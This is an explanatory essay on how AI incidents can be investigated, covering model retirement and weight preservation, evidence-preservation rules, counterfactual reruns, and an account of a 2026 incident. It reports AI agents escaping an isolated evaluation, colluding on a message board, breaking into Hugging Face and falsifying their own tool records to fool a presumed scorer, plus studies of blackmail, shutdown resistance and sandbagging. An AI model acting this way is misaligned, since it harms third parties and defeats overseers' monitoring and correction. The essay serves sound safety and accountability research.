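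Providers often give short notice before withdrawing a model. According to a recent version of Anthropic's list, the company announced on 30 September 2026 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would leave the API on 30 November. Most of its other recent retirements also came about two months after the announcement, and one came nearly four months after. If the shop's assistant had been running on Sonnet 4.5 and the false approval had happened on 25 November, the customer would have complained a week later, after the shop had lost access to the model. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft also publish retirement schedules.

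Providers retire models because keeping them available is expensive. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) says the cost and complexity grow roughly in proportion to the number of models offered. Storing a model's files is much cheaper than keeping servers ready to run it, so a provider can stop serving a model without deleting it. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released, and every model it put to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists.

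Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praised the commitment as going further than anything he had seen from other AI companies, but noted that practical access to old models remained unsolved. Anthropic is exploring ways to keep some models available to the public after retirement. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process.

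Anthropic promised to preserve model weights for reasons other than incident investigation, including the interests of users who like a particular model, research on past models, and the possibility that models have morally relevant preferences. The company also worries about safety, since some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid replacement in tests using fictional scenarios. The promise does not mention the serving stack, the hidden instructions or the classifiers. It might not cover an experimental model that failed during training or testing, and it would end if the company closed.

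When Anthropic retires a model, it will also interview the model about its development and use, and keep the responses. This has little in common with an accident investigator's interview of a pilot, because a pilot can usually remember the flight, while a model has no record of a past conversation unless someone puts it in the context.

Downloadable weights avoid part of the problem. If the shop runs an open-weight model such as Qwen on its own computers, the developer cannot withdraw or quietly change it, and the shop can preserve the serving software too. Other investigators can download the same files and check the shop's results. The advantage is smaller if the shop rents the open model from a hosting company, because the host controls the hardware and software and may have compressed the weights to save money.

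### The duty to preserve wreckage

Accident investigators rely on legal requirements, rather than voluntary promises, to preserve evidence. eCFR's *Preservation of aircraft wreckage, mail, cargo, and records*, a US federal regulation, requires an aircraft's operator to preserve the wreckage and cargo after any accident or incident it must report. The operator must also preserve the flight and voice recordings and all maintenance and crew records until the NTSB takes custody of the material, including the wreckage and cargo, or releases it. The operator must keep internal documents and memoranda about the accident until the board agrees otherwise.

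Before the board takes custody, people may move the wreckage only as far as necessary to free someone who is injured or trapped, to protect the wreckage from further damage, or to protect the public from injury. If possible, they should first record where everything lay in sketches, notes and photographs. The regulation therefore puts safety ahead of preserving evidence, but requires a record of what was disturbed.

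An AI provider could follow the same procedure. Before rolling back a faulty change, it would save the weights, software build, hidden instructions and routing rules then in use, along with the time of each later change. The copies would be a much better record than a photograph of wreckage, because someone could run them.

### Article 73 of the EU's AI Act

The nearest European equivalent is a paragraph in Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, which covers serious incidents involving high-risk systems. The provider must normally report such an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. During the investigation, it may not alter the system "in a way which may affect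 any subsequent evaluation of the causes" before informing the authorities.

This is weaker than the aviation rule. The provider has to inform the authorities but does not need their permission, and the paragraph does not require it to keep a copy of the old version. The restriction covers investigations that involve altering the system, but it is unclear whether an ordinary repair counts as one, or whether the restriction applies before the provider files its report. A company could plausibly replace a faulty model on the first day, report the incident on the fifteenth and argue that it had complied.

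The Commission may clarify some of this. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the Commission's draft guidance prohibits providers from altering a system during the investigation without telling the authorities, if the change could affect later analysis. The Commission put the draft out for consultation in September 2025 and had not published a final version as of July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

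Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* lists the duty to report serious incidents, Article 73, as in force since 2 August 2026. But it probably applies to few systems yet, if any, because ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows that the postponed high-risk rules include the ones that determine which systems are high-risk. Under the text of the Digital Omnibus on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, most high-risk systems already on the market when those rules take effect will stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly.

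Many high-risk systems will also depend on a model from another company. Suppose a firm sells software that ranks job applicants using a model accessed through an API. Article 73 binds the firm as the provider of the high-risk system, but the model company could retire the snapshot while the firm was still investigating. The Act will require the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and assistance the firm needs to comply. A careful firm would use that agreement to require the model company to keep the snapshot after an incident. The EU's AI Office will also be able to order some companies to retain data and documents, though the text does not specify whether that includes a model's weights.

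### Containing a model and keeping it for study

Providers have good reasons to act fast. If an agent is breaking into other companies' computers, as OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face case, the first priority is to stop it. Even with an ordinary fault, users get more bad answers each hour the fix is delayed. Anthropic could not reasonably have left its misconfigured TPU servers running so that outsiders could study them.

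The conflict between fixing a system and preserving evidence is easier to resolve with software than at a crash site. A provider can stop a model by cutting off its users and tools, without deleting its files. It can also store a copy of the faulty version under restricted access and repair the one that customers use. The main danger to the evidence is routine work, when engineers overwrite an old configuration or reuse a server without thinking about a future investigation.

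A sealed copy of the weights would not be enough, because it would not include the 2025 bugs, which were in the stack, or the 2026 changes, which were in the harness. Even a full copy of the software might not reproduce the compiler bug without the right type of chip and a similar batch. The provider would have to archive the weights, stack and harness together, and perhaps keep some old hardware working.

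Security is a more serious objection to keeping the model. A model that can carry out cyberattacks is worth stealing, so a provider might reasonably prefer to delete every copy. But deletion would make it harder to learn why the model behaved as it did, and whether its successors, which may share much of its training, are likely to do the same. The provider will usually be guarding other powerful models anyway. Investigators could work inside the provider's secure facilities, using simulated tools instead of a live internet connection, although invented tool responses would weaken the evidence, as they do in any replay.

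Outsiders would also need some assurance that the sealed model was the one that failed. At the time of the incident, the provider could give a regulator a digital fingerprint of the files, which the regulator could use to check for later changes without holding the weights. The fingerprint would not prove that the provider had sealed the right version, so investigators would also need the deployment records.

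A provider cannot withdraw a model whose weights are already public, because no one can recall the copies. Those copies let investigators keep studying the model, but they also make it impossible to contain.

For hosted models, the cost of keeping sealed copies should be manageable. The NTSB needs separate space for each wrecked aircraft, but thousands of conversations may have used the same model snapshot, so one archived copy would serve for all of them. A shop with a complaint about a kettle could never justify preserving a model for that complaint alone, but it could use a copy kept because of someone else's more serious incident, if the provider let it rerun the logged conversation on that copy.

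## How can rerunning a model show why it failed?

Suppose the provider has kept the snapshot and lets the shop use it, and the shop has the full context of the kettle conversation. The shop can then investigate why the assistant fails by doing a counterfactual rerun, which means changing one thing and comparing the failure rates before and after. Drug trials work similarly, except that every rerun starts from the same saved context, while patients all differ.

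### Comparing failure rates

The shop first restores the moment just before the assistant replied. For a simple chat, it sends the saved context again. Restoring an agent's state can take some repair work. In *AndroidFlux* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, researchers repeated the recorded actions from 80 failed runs and reached the original error in 65. They rebuilt the phone's state by hand for the other 15, often because earlier tasks had left something behind.

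The shop then defines failure, preferably with a yes-or-no question, such as whether the reply tells the customer that the shop has approved her refund. It should choose the question before seeing any results, so that nobody scores borderline replies more leniently after a change.

Suppose the assistant fails in 60 of 200 reruns. The shop suspects a sentence in its hidden instructions, "Settle the customer's question in your first reply." It deletes that sentence, leaves everything else alone and gets 12 failures in another 200 runs. The failure rate has fallen from 30 to 6 per cent, a difference of 24 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is

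√(0.30 × 0.70 / 200 + 0.06 × 0.94 / 200) ≈ 0.0365,

or about 3.7 points. A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, from roughly 17 to 31 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. If the shop had stopped at 20 runs of each version, with six failures and one, the fall would have looked about the same, but the interval would have stretched from roughly 3 to 47 points.

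These rates also help explain the original incident. The assistant fails 30 per cent of the time with the sentence and 6 per cent without it, so at most 6 in every 30 failures with the sentence would have happened anyway. If the estimated rates are right, the chance that the sentence made the difference in any one of those failures is therefore at least 24 in 30, or 80 per cent.

When comparing the two versions, the shop should alternate between them, because if it ran one on Monday and the other on Tuesday, a change at the provider could look like an effect of the edit. It should also repeat any promising result with fresh runs, because an investigator who tries 20 edits that do nothing has about a 64 per cent chance that at least one will appear to matter at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

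### When the failure is rare

If the assistant failed only once in 1,000 runs, the shop would need about 3,000 reruns for a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one failure. It would need about 47,000 runs of each version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that an edit had halved the rate to 1 in 2,000. The shop might be able to afford that for a short chat, but not for an agent that works for hours.

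A successful rerun does not rule out a fault in the model. Even after 200 reruns without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1.5 per cent. (With no failures, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit is roughly three divided by the number of runs.) At that rate, a shop with 10,000 similar conversations a month would make about 150 false approvals a month.

Exact replay is most useful for rare failures. If the shop logged the seed and used a deterministic server, it can reproduce a one-in-a-thousand failure on the first attempt, including any reasoning that nobody saved. It can then resample from partway through, for example just after the assistant writes, "The check says eligible, so this is approved." The assistant might fail nine times in ten from that point, and a few dozen reruns would show what could still have prevented the failure, but not why the assistant occasionally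 writes that sentence. If the log already contains the reasoning, the shop can restart from there without the seed.

The seed is less useful after an edit, because the edit shifts the probabilities and the same random draws may then pick different tokens, so the shop still has to measure how often the failure occurs over many runs.

### Deciding what to test

Testing every sentence in a long context would be slow, because there may be hundreds. Investigators usually shortlist sentences to test by reading the log, but readers are not very good at spotting the cause. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, which contains 184 annotated failures from 127 systems in which several agents share a task. The paper defines the decisive error as the earliest step at which a correct action would have turned failure into success.

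Three experts spent about 84 hours in total reading the logs to find these steps, and each was unsure of 15 to 30 per cent of their annotations. The best automated method, in which a language model reads the log, identified the responsible agent 53.5 per cent of the time but the exact step only 14.2 per cent of the time. On the one system that engineers had built by hand, no method found the exact step more than 8.77 per cent of the time. The language models tested are now old, and newer ones may do better. More fundamentally, the experts did not rerun the systems with the supposed error corrected, so the benchmark measures agreement with expert readers, who may have been wrong.

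Later benchmarks have tried to fix this. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, Who&When Pro repeats a recorded run up to a chosen step and then inserts one error, a method that has produced 12,326 failures with known causes. However, inserted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) supplies 220 natural failures along with the working systems, so researchers can rerun them.

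Counts from logs can mislead even when every entry is accurate. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined a large set of agent-safety tests to see how malicious instructions had reached the agents in successful attacks. Responses from online services carried 84.9 per cent of these instructions, but 84.6 per cent of the test cases the researchers could classify used that route. The high share therefore doesn't show that agents are especially trusting of such services.

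Rerunning a model can show which guesses about its failure are right. *DoVer* (2025) treats each explanation drawn from a log as a hypothesis, changes the message or plan suspected of causing the failure, and resumes the run. The system must be able to save and restore its state, and adding that ability took the developers considerable work.

The test also needs to account for luck. *CausalFlow* (2026) has a language model propose several corrections to a step, reruns what follows, and counts the step as responsible if even one correction leads to success. If an agent recovers by luck one time in ten, five useless corrections have a 41 per cent chance of producing at least one success. Canale and Soulis used placebo runs, which repeat the agent's original action, to guard against mistaking a lucky recovery for the effect of a correction.

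### CHIVE: automating the investigation

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, a system developed through Anthropic's fellowship programme that automates the whole procedure. CHIVE takes prompts, mostly from a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and generates 30 responses to each. An investigating model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, flags unexpected behaviour and proposes explanations. It then edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and counts how often the behaviour recurs, and it repeats this for 5 to 15 edits. A separate judging step then scores how well the experiments support the explanation.

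The Gemma coding error mentioned earlier was one of its cases. Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by its first input, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, claiming, for example, that it ran from 2 to 9. When CHIVE renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

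Another model invented a file name when it called a tool. Its instructions told it to respond with "NO other text", and without that rule it pointed out that the file was missing. An incident investigator would want to find something like this, because the rule looks harmless and is easy to overlook.

A thorough investigation costs about $1.90 in fees for the investigating model, excluding the cost of running the model under study. Karvonen and colleagues rely on the measured effects of the edits rather than treating CHIVE's written explanations as established truth, since many are probably incomplete or partly wrong. They also check those effects. When another agent tried to reproduce the edits from a description, about 90 per cent had the same effect. A similar check rejected about 10 per cent of edits for changing more than one thing.

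CHIVE works best on common behaviour in short conversations. It investigates only behaviour that occurs in at least 30 per cent of responses, and the real conversations it uses are at most 8,000 characters long. Many incidents involve rarer behaviour and much longer runs. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge in a summary for Anthropic's research blog that most of the behaviours it investigates are fairly simple.

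### Finding where the run went wrong

When a run has many steps, the investigator also has to decide which one to restart from. Shah gives the example of a support agent that receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, makes the payment and writes a polite confirmation. The payment happens at the third step, but the agent decided to make it at the second.

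Restarting from each step in turn can locate that decision, but a restart from the order lookup also gives the agent another chance to decide, so the lookup will seem to matter even if it is irrelevant. Shah therefore looks for the latest step from which a restart still significantly changes the outcome. If the agent refuses the refund in 70 per cent of restarts from the lookup or the decision, but in none from the payment, the decision committed the agent to paying. Shah has checked this rule only on artificial systems in which he had planted the cause.

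The same approach works within a chain of thought. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) chose ten maths problems that a version of DeepSeek's R1 model solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect answer to each problem, and restarted the model 100 times from each sentence of its reasoning. The reasoning averaged 144 sentences, so analysing one answer required about 14,400 reruns. They then compared the final answers that followed the original sentence with those that followed a replacement with a different meaning.

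Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had the largest effects. When the researchers instead interrupted the model at each sentence and demanded an immediate answer, calculations seemed most important. A calculation may supply the number in the answer but follow almost automatically from a plan made much earlier. An investigator of the refund case might similarly find that the words "your refund is approved" were nearly inevitable once the assistant had planned to settle the matter at once.

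### Whether the model's stated reason is the real one

A chain of thought often includes an apparent motive. Macar and colleagues tested some of these motives in a fictional scenario in which a model can threaten to expose a man's affair. For each of four models, they took 20 runs that ended in blackmail and restarted each run 100 times from every sentence. Models often repeat an idea that has been removed, so the researchers kept resampling until it no longer came back.

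Some of the models had written sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." Self-preservation was the easiest kind of idea to remove, taking one to four attempts. Removing it made almost no difference to the outcome, though someone reading the log would probably quote such a sentence as the motive. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more influence. Macar and colleagues suggest that the remarks about survival were closer to rationalisation after the fact.

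This doesn't entirely rule out self-preservation. The experiment shows that the written sentences mattered little, but every rerun used the same scenario, so it doesn't show whether the model would have behaved the same without a threat to itself. An investigator would have to remove the threat from the context to test that.

A model's reasoning can also omit something that influenced its answer. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured one of the wrong answers. They found 40 questions on which the hint made that answer at least 10 percentage points more likely, and for each they chose a response that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then pasted increasingly long portions of that response's reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The more they included, the more likely the model became to give the hinted answer, and the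 increase was usually gradual. The hint had biased many small choices in the reasoning, and no single sentence revealed its influence.

Investigators can test whether a hint influenced a model's answers by deleting it from the context and rerunning the model. If the answers change, the hint had an influence, regardless of what the model wrote. Asking the model what influenced it is a weaker test. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and neither did better than a different model trained on the same data. The researchers found no sign that the models had private knowledge of what caused their behaviour.

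### What an edit really changes

Deleting "Settle the customer's question in your first reply" removes a demand for speed, but it also shortens the instructions and may make them sound less brisk. To separate these effects, the shop could replace the sentence with a neutral one of the same length. It should also try several wordings of each edit, since a particular wording may have its own effect.

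Some edits change very little besides the suspected cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues, who put the same false claim either in a model's own reasoning or in a message from a user or tool. Models openly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it seemed to come from a user or tool. Since the wording was the same, the apparent source must have made the difference.

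Editing an agent's history is harder, because the history has to match the systems the agent has acted on. If an agent has already paid a refund, the investigator can delete the payment from the transcript, but the shop's accounts will still show it. The agent then faces a situation that could never have occurred. The investigator should either restart the run from before the payment or change both records.

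An edit that has no effect is not conclusive either. Macar and colleagues inserted doubts and ethical objections into the reasoning of models that were planning blackmail or threatening to expose wrongdoing. Sentences that the researchers wrote or took from other runs usually changed the outcome very little. When the researchers instead resampled until the model produced a similar thought of its own, the effects were much larger and in some cases stopped the behaviour completely. An inserted sentence may fail because the model ignores text that does not fit its reasoning, even if the idea would otherwise have mattered.

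*Why did my model do that?*, an Alignment Forum post on investigating model behaviour, describes editing the prompt as its most effective way to check a hypothesis, but says it is hard to know what an edit has actually changed. It recommends looking for agreement between methods that are unlikely to share a fault.

### Does a model resist being shut down?

Shutdown experiments show how much the interpretation of an edit can matter. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, a 2025 paper from the AI safety organisation Palisade Research, describes tests of whether models would try to prevent their own shutdown. Researchers gave the models maths problems and told them partway through that asking for another would shut them down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, which looked like self-preservation.

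Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to type a command to request each problem. On the third request, it learned that the next request would trigger the shutdown before it could submit its answers. The researchers ran each version 1,000 times and counted the model as complying only if it typed the command on its next turn.

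| What the researchers told the model | Runs in which it complied |
|---|---|
| Original instructions, with no advance warning | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will also replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, with shutdown only after it submits its answers | 100% |

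The clearer instructions also ended resistance in two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had resisted because it was unclear whether to finish the task or allow the shutdown. It also concluded that this experiment gave little evidence of a survival drive, but did not claim to have ruled one out.

A commenter on the post objected that a clear order might outweigh a model's reasons for avoiding shutdown, so compliance wouldn't show that the model had none. The commenter was concerned that a model could infer that staying on is useful for almost any goal. One of the researchers replied that the goal of finishing this particular task was enough to explain the results.

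Delaying the shutdown provided better evidence than adding orders did, because it removed the conflict without telling the model how to resolve it. The model's compliance after the delay is evidence against a strong desire to stay on regardless of the task. But it can't settle the commenter's point, since a model that avoids shutdown only to finish its work would also comply once the work was done.

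*Why did my model do that?* prompted a similar dispute about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly on a test. OpenAI's o3 sandbags less as instructions against it become more explicit. A co-author commented under the post that this pattern fits either confusion about what the user wants or a hidden aim of being deployed. The co-author gave more weight to two independent changes that ended the sandbagging without explicitly telling the model not to do it.

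The wording of the instructions also makes the shutdown results harder to interpret. Google DeepMind's clearest instructions also told the model to keep typing the command, so they changed more than the order of priority. Palisade's own clarifications reduced resistance but didn't eliminate it, and Google DeepMind found them less effective than its own. Palisade later ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, reported in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. To the researchers' surprise, models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the hidden instructions than in the user's message.

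*How to design environments for understanding model motives* warns that flaws such as conflicting instructions can produce behaviour that seems interesting but reveals little about a model's motives. This is a serious problem for an experiment about motives, but an incident investigator may be satisfied to find conflicting instructions, because the company can fix them.

### Several causes at once

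So far the shop has tested one suspect at a time. Suppose it finds the following failure rates:

| | Ambiguous order record | Clear order record |
|---|---|---|
| With the "first reply" sentence | 30% | 5% |
| Without the sentence | 6% | 5% |

The assistant originally failed 30 per cent of the time. Deleting the sentence lowers that rate by 24 percentage points, and clarifying the record lowers it by 25. The reductions add up to more than 30 points because most of the failures needed both causes. Either change would prevent nearly all of those failures, so it isn't useful to ask which was the real cause.

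Some investigators still want to divide the responsibility, for instance to decide which team should act. Shah borrows a method from game theory called the Shapley value, which averages how much each factor adds over every order in which the factors could come into play. He tested it on an artificial run that fails only if two steps both go wrong. Each step goes wrong with probability 0.3 when redrawn, so if both are redrawn the run fails 9 per cent of the time. Fixing one step in its failed state raises this to 30 per cent, and fixing the other as well raises it to 100. The share for each step is therefore

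½ × [(0.30 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.30)] = 0.455.

Shah's software estimated shares of 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps. The calculation treats the steps fairly, but the shares don't measure what proportion of failures each fix would prevent.

Testing causes one at a time can also miss them when either is enough to produce the failure. If there is another instruction, "Never keep a customer waiting", deleting either sentence alone may change nothing, because the other has the same effect. An investigator who tests them only separately would wrongly rule out both. Investigators of the 737's rudder had a related difficulty, because the valve passed its tests until they found the combination of conditions that made it fail.

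Investigators can test suspected causes in combination, but the number of tests grows quickly. Ten suspected causes make 45 pairs, which take 9,000 runs at 200 runs per pair, and there are 1,024 possible combinations in all. One approach that needs fewer runs is to remove all ten at once and, if the failure stops, restore them in groups to find which ones bring it back.

### When the model suspects a test

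A model may behave differently if the rerun looks like a test. In the shutdown experiment, Gemini often wrote in its reasoning that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. Among the runs in which the model failed to comply, Google DeepMind found this in 33 per cent of those without advance warning and 89 per cent of the much smaller number with it. Without a matching figure for the runs in which it complied, these percentages can't show whether suspicion caused the resistance.

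Replaying a real incident has an advantage over using an invented scenario, because the original context adds no new signs of a test. The investigator's changes can add them, though. For example, an edited order record might have an impossible date, or a simulated payment service might respond in an unusual format.

The shop can check for this by comparing its unedited reruns with similar live conversations. If the assistant fails in 30 per cent of reruns but only 2 per cent of the live conversations, the reruns differ in some important way, though not necessarily because the model suspects a test. The shop could also state in the prompt that the conversation is a test. If the failure rate hardly changes, suspicion is probably not a major influence.

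Investigators who search the chain of thought for remarks about tests will find only the suspicions that the model writes down. Karvonen and colleagues cite a model's unwritten awareness of being tested as an example of a cause that has no clean edit. In such cases, investigators may have to examine the model's internal workings.

### From trigger to disposition

Comparing two runs can show the effect only of things that differ between them. The shop's reruns all use the same weights, so they cannot show how training produced a disposition, but they can show the range of situations in which it appears.

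CHIVE tested when a model would replace a user's data with a sine wave, as it had done when converting code to MATLAB, a programming language. In CHIVE's tests, the model also tended to do this with other MATLAB prompts, but never with R or JavaScript. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, is also developing ways to infer models' tendencies from how they behave in varied environments.

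Investigators have to compare different weights to find where a disposition came from. Developers usually save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. The provider could run the kettle conversation 200 times on each of several checkpoints and look for a jump in the failure rate. If the rate rose only once across 16 training stages, the provider could find the stage responsible by testing four checkpoints, halving the range each time. Very early checkpoints might not help, because a model that cannot yet hold a conversation cannot fail in the same way.

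The next step is to examine the training data from that stage. Karvonen and colleagues discuss a real case in which a model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Researchers linked this to faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies had not.

To test whether suspicious data caused the behaviour, the provider would return to the earlier checkpoint and train again without that data. It would need to do this more than once, because the order of the training examples and other random choices can also affect the result. Repeating a short final stage may be practical, but retraining a large model from the start would usually be far too expensive. A smaller model is cheaper to retrain, though it may not develop the same disposition.

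Investigators can also study a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools for reading another model's activations and asked it to predict which edits would change that model's behaviour. Claude did no better with the tools than by reading the transcript alone. The same kinds of tools had worked well on models that researchers had trained to hide a quirk, but such quirks may leave unusually clear traces.

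The tools may also be less useful for suggesting explanations than they first appear. In the Russian case, researchers found the explanation with a tool that describes activations in words. Karvonen and colleagues gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour and asked for their five best guesses at the cause. One model listed the correct cause among its first three guesses in six of ten attempts, and the other did so in all ten.

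In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) likewise found that a model's raw activations did little to distinguish the step that caused an agent's failure from the other steps. They developed a way to train a separate system to extract more useful information from the activations. Changing activations and observing the effect would give stronger evidence than reading them, because it is an experiment, but Karvonen and colleagues did not let their predictor do this.

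An outside investigator who has the weights can study the model's activations and run as many edited versions of the conversation as the budget allows. The provider normally keeps the checkpoints and training data, so the investigator needs the provider's help to trace a disposition to its origin.

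## What could investigators establish about the 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident?

The outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face had far more detailed records than the shop in the refund case, including the agents' full reasoning. But they could not run the model that had produced most of those records, so they had to read them to work out what had happened and, as far as they could, why.

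### What happened

In July 2026, OpenAI was using an evaluation called ExploitGym to test how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. The agents worked in isolated environments without direct internet access, and OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities.

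Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat, and some began leaving notes for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages. About 1,200 agents eventually used the server as a message board. Agents also used flaws in the server to reach the internet, where they found exposed login details of Hugging Face users. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 agents took part in an attack that reached Hugging Face's internal systems and copied private data and code.

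Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, its staff linked the break-in to OpenAI's agents on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials while responding to the break-in. Its investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account. The two companies' records matched, so neither needed to rerun anything to establish whose agents were involved.

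### The evidence

OpenAI published its report on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an independent account the same day. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* describes what they learned in six days on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and its raw chain of thought, and many ran to millions of tokens. They also had a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. Nobody could have read all this in six days, so the investigators had AI agents analyse it, using about $400,000 of free API credits from OpenAI. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

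During their first two visits, the investigators lacked most of the transcripts and worked with about 285 that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, they tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages from the board to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. Fifteen concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the exercise on a larger scale and estimated that the selected transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of agent activity.

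For the third visit, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, which it chose with a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators already had some of them. They drew a fresh sample of 100 messages and found the exact action behind 93 and the likely author of six more. Allowing for sampling error, the share of all messages that could be traced this way is above about 95 per cent. The test works because the board and the transcripts were separate records, so a gap in one could show up in the other. The searchers off Elba could judge their progress in a similar way, by comparing the weight of the wreckage they had raised with that of a complete Comet.

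The extra transcripts changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own records. They also found that "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing in messages, usually referred to an agent that was organising much of the work. They had previously assumed it meant a stage in a joint project.

Even the larger set had no proper comparison group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but its search selected only those that had used the board. Investigators could learn from the transcripts what these agents had in common, but not whether the other agents had it too, so Pakhomov and Nijkamp's warning about counts from logs applies.

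### Missing and falsified records

The transcripts included approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct these in the time available. The investigators needed the times of individual actions to work out which agent had influenced which. They looked for moments when an agent saw the real time, for instance by asking its computer for the date. They then estimated the times in between by assuming that the agent worked at a steady pace.

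To check the method, they hid known times and estimated them from the known times nearby. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8 per cent of some 139,000 estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Because known times tend to cluster, this check is a poor guide to the method's accuracy in parts of a transcript with few known times, or at its beginning and end.

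Some agents' environments also sometimes reset, which returned the agent to an earlier state and removed the latest part of its transcript. One agent later found messages on the board that it had written before a reset, and noted in its reasoning that it did not remember sending them. An unknown number of other transcripts stop too early. Allowing for these gaps, the investigators believe they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

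False entries are harder for an investigator to allow for than known gaps. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 per cent, contain tool records that an agent falsified. These records show commands the computer did not run, or output the commands did not produce. The agents had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed an automated scorer would search their transcripts for cheating. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI was not using such a scorer.

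All the falsified entries the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. They cannot rule out subtler ones, and they expect the true figure to be somewhat above their estimate of 7 per cent. The automated search that produced that estimate missed a falsified entry by the agent that had founded the main board.

The agents showed no sign of trying to alter their chains of thought, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read those too. This helped the investigators, because the agents described their tests there as they ran them. The false entries would have been much harder to detect from a log of actions alone.

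Investigators could also check such a log without the missing model by rerunning the recorded commands, as Liu and Lu did with their failed runs. If a recorded output was false, the rerun should produce a different one. But the investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's systems, and they would have needed a copy of everything the agents had touched, including a simulated Hugging Face. They would also have had to separate false entries from the harmless mismatches that Liu and Lu found in genuine logs.

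OpenAI's report says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, but Wijk and colleagues found altered output in transcripts that OpenAI had given them. Both statements could be true if the monitors read a different log or if OpenAI was describing other runs, but neither report shows whether either explanation is correct.

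OpenAI made its copy of the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the board. The investigators saw agents try to delete or edit messages but saw no attempt succeed. They think it unlikely that agents altered the copy in any way that matters, but cannot rule it out.

Events before 7 July are much less well documented. Agents had been leaving one another notes on the package server since May, and in late June some of them gained administrator rights over it. Heavy agent traffic took the server down on 4 July, and OpenAI replaced it over the next two days. OpenAI reports taking the old server offline and says it "preserved its storage". According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI attested that the switch wiped the cache and erased all the messages on the earlier board.

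These may be two descriptions of the same event, since a new server would start empty even if OpenAI had kept the old one's disks. At least some evidence of the earlier messages survives, because OpenAI's report quotes one that an agent wrote on 12 May. But the investigators saw only one transcript from before the switch. For the rest of that period, they had OpenAI's assurance that they weren't missing any critical steps.

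### AI agents as analysts

The investigators had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. These agents searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents when doing so had a downside. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators did not have time to read much of the output from several of the searches.

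The investigators caught some mistakes by their analysis agents. One agent missed a large amount of data in a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The results also depended on the search criteria. One search found that at least 20 per cent of the agents under investigation had expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier searches with looser criteria, which also counted some other ways of tampering with the scorer, gave about 50 per cent.

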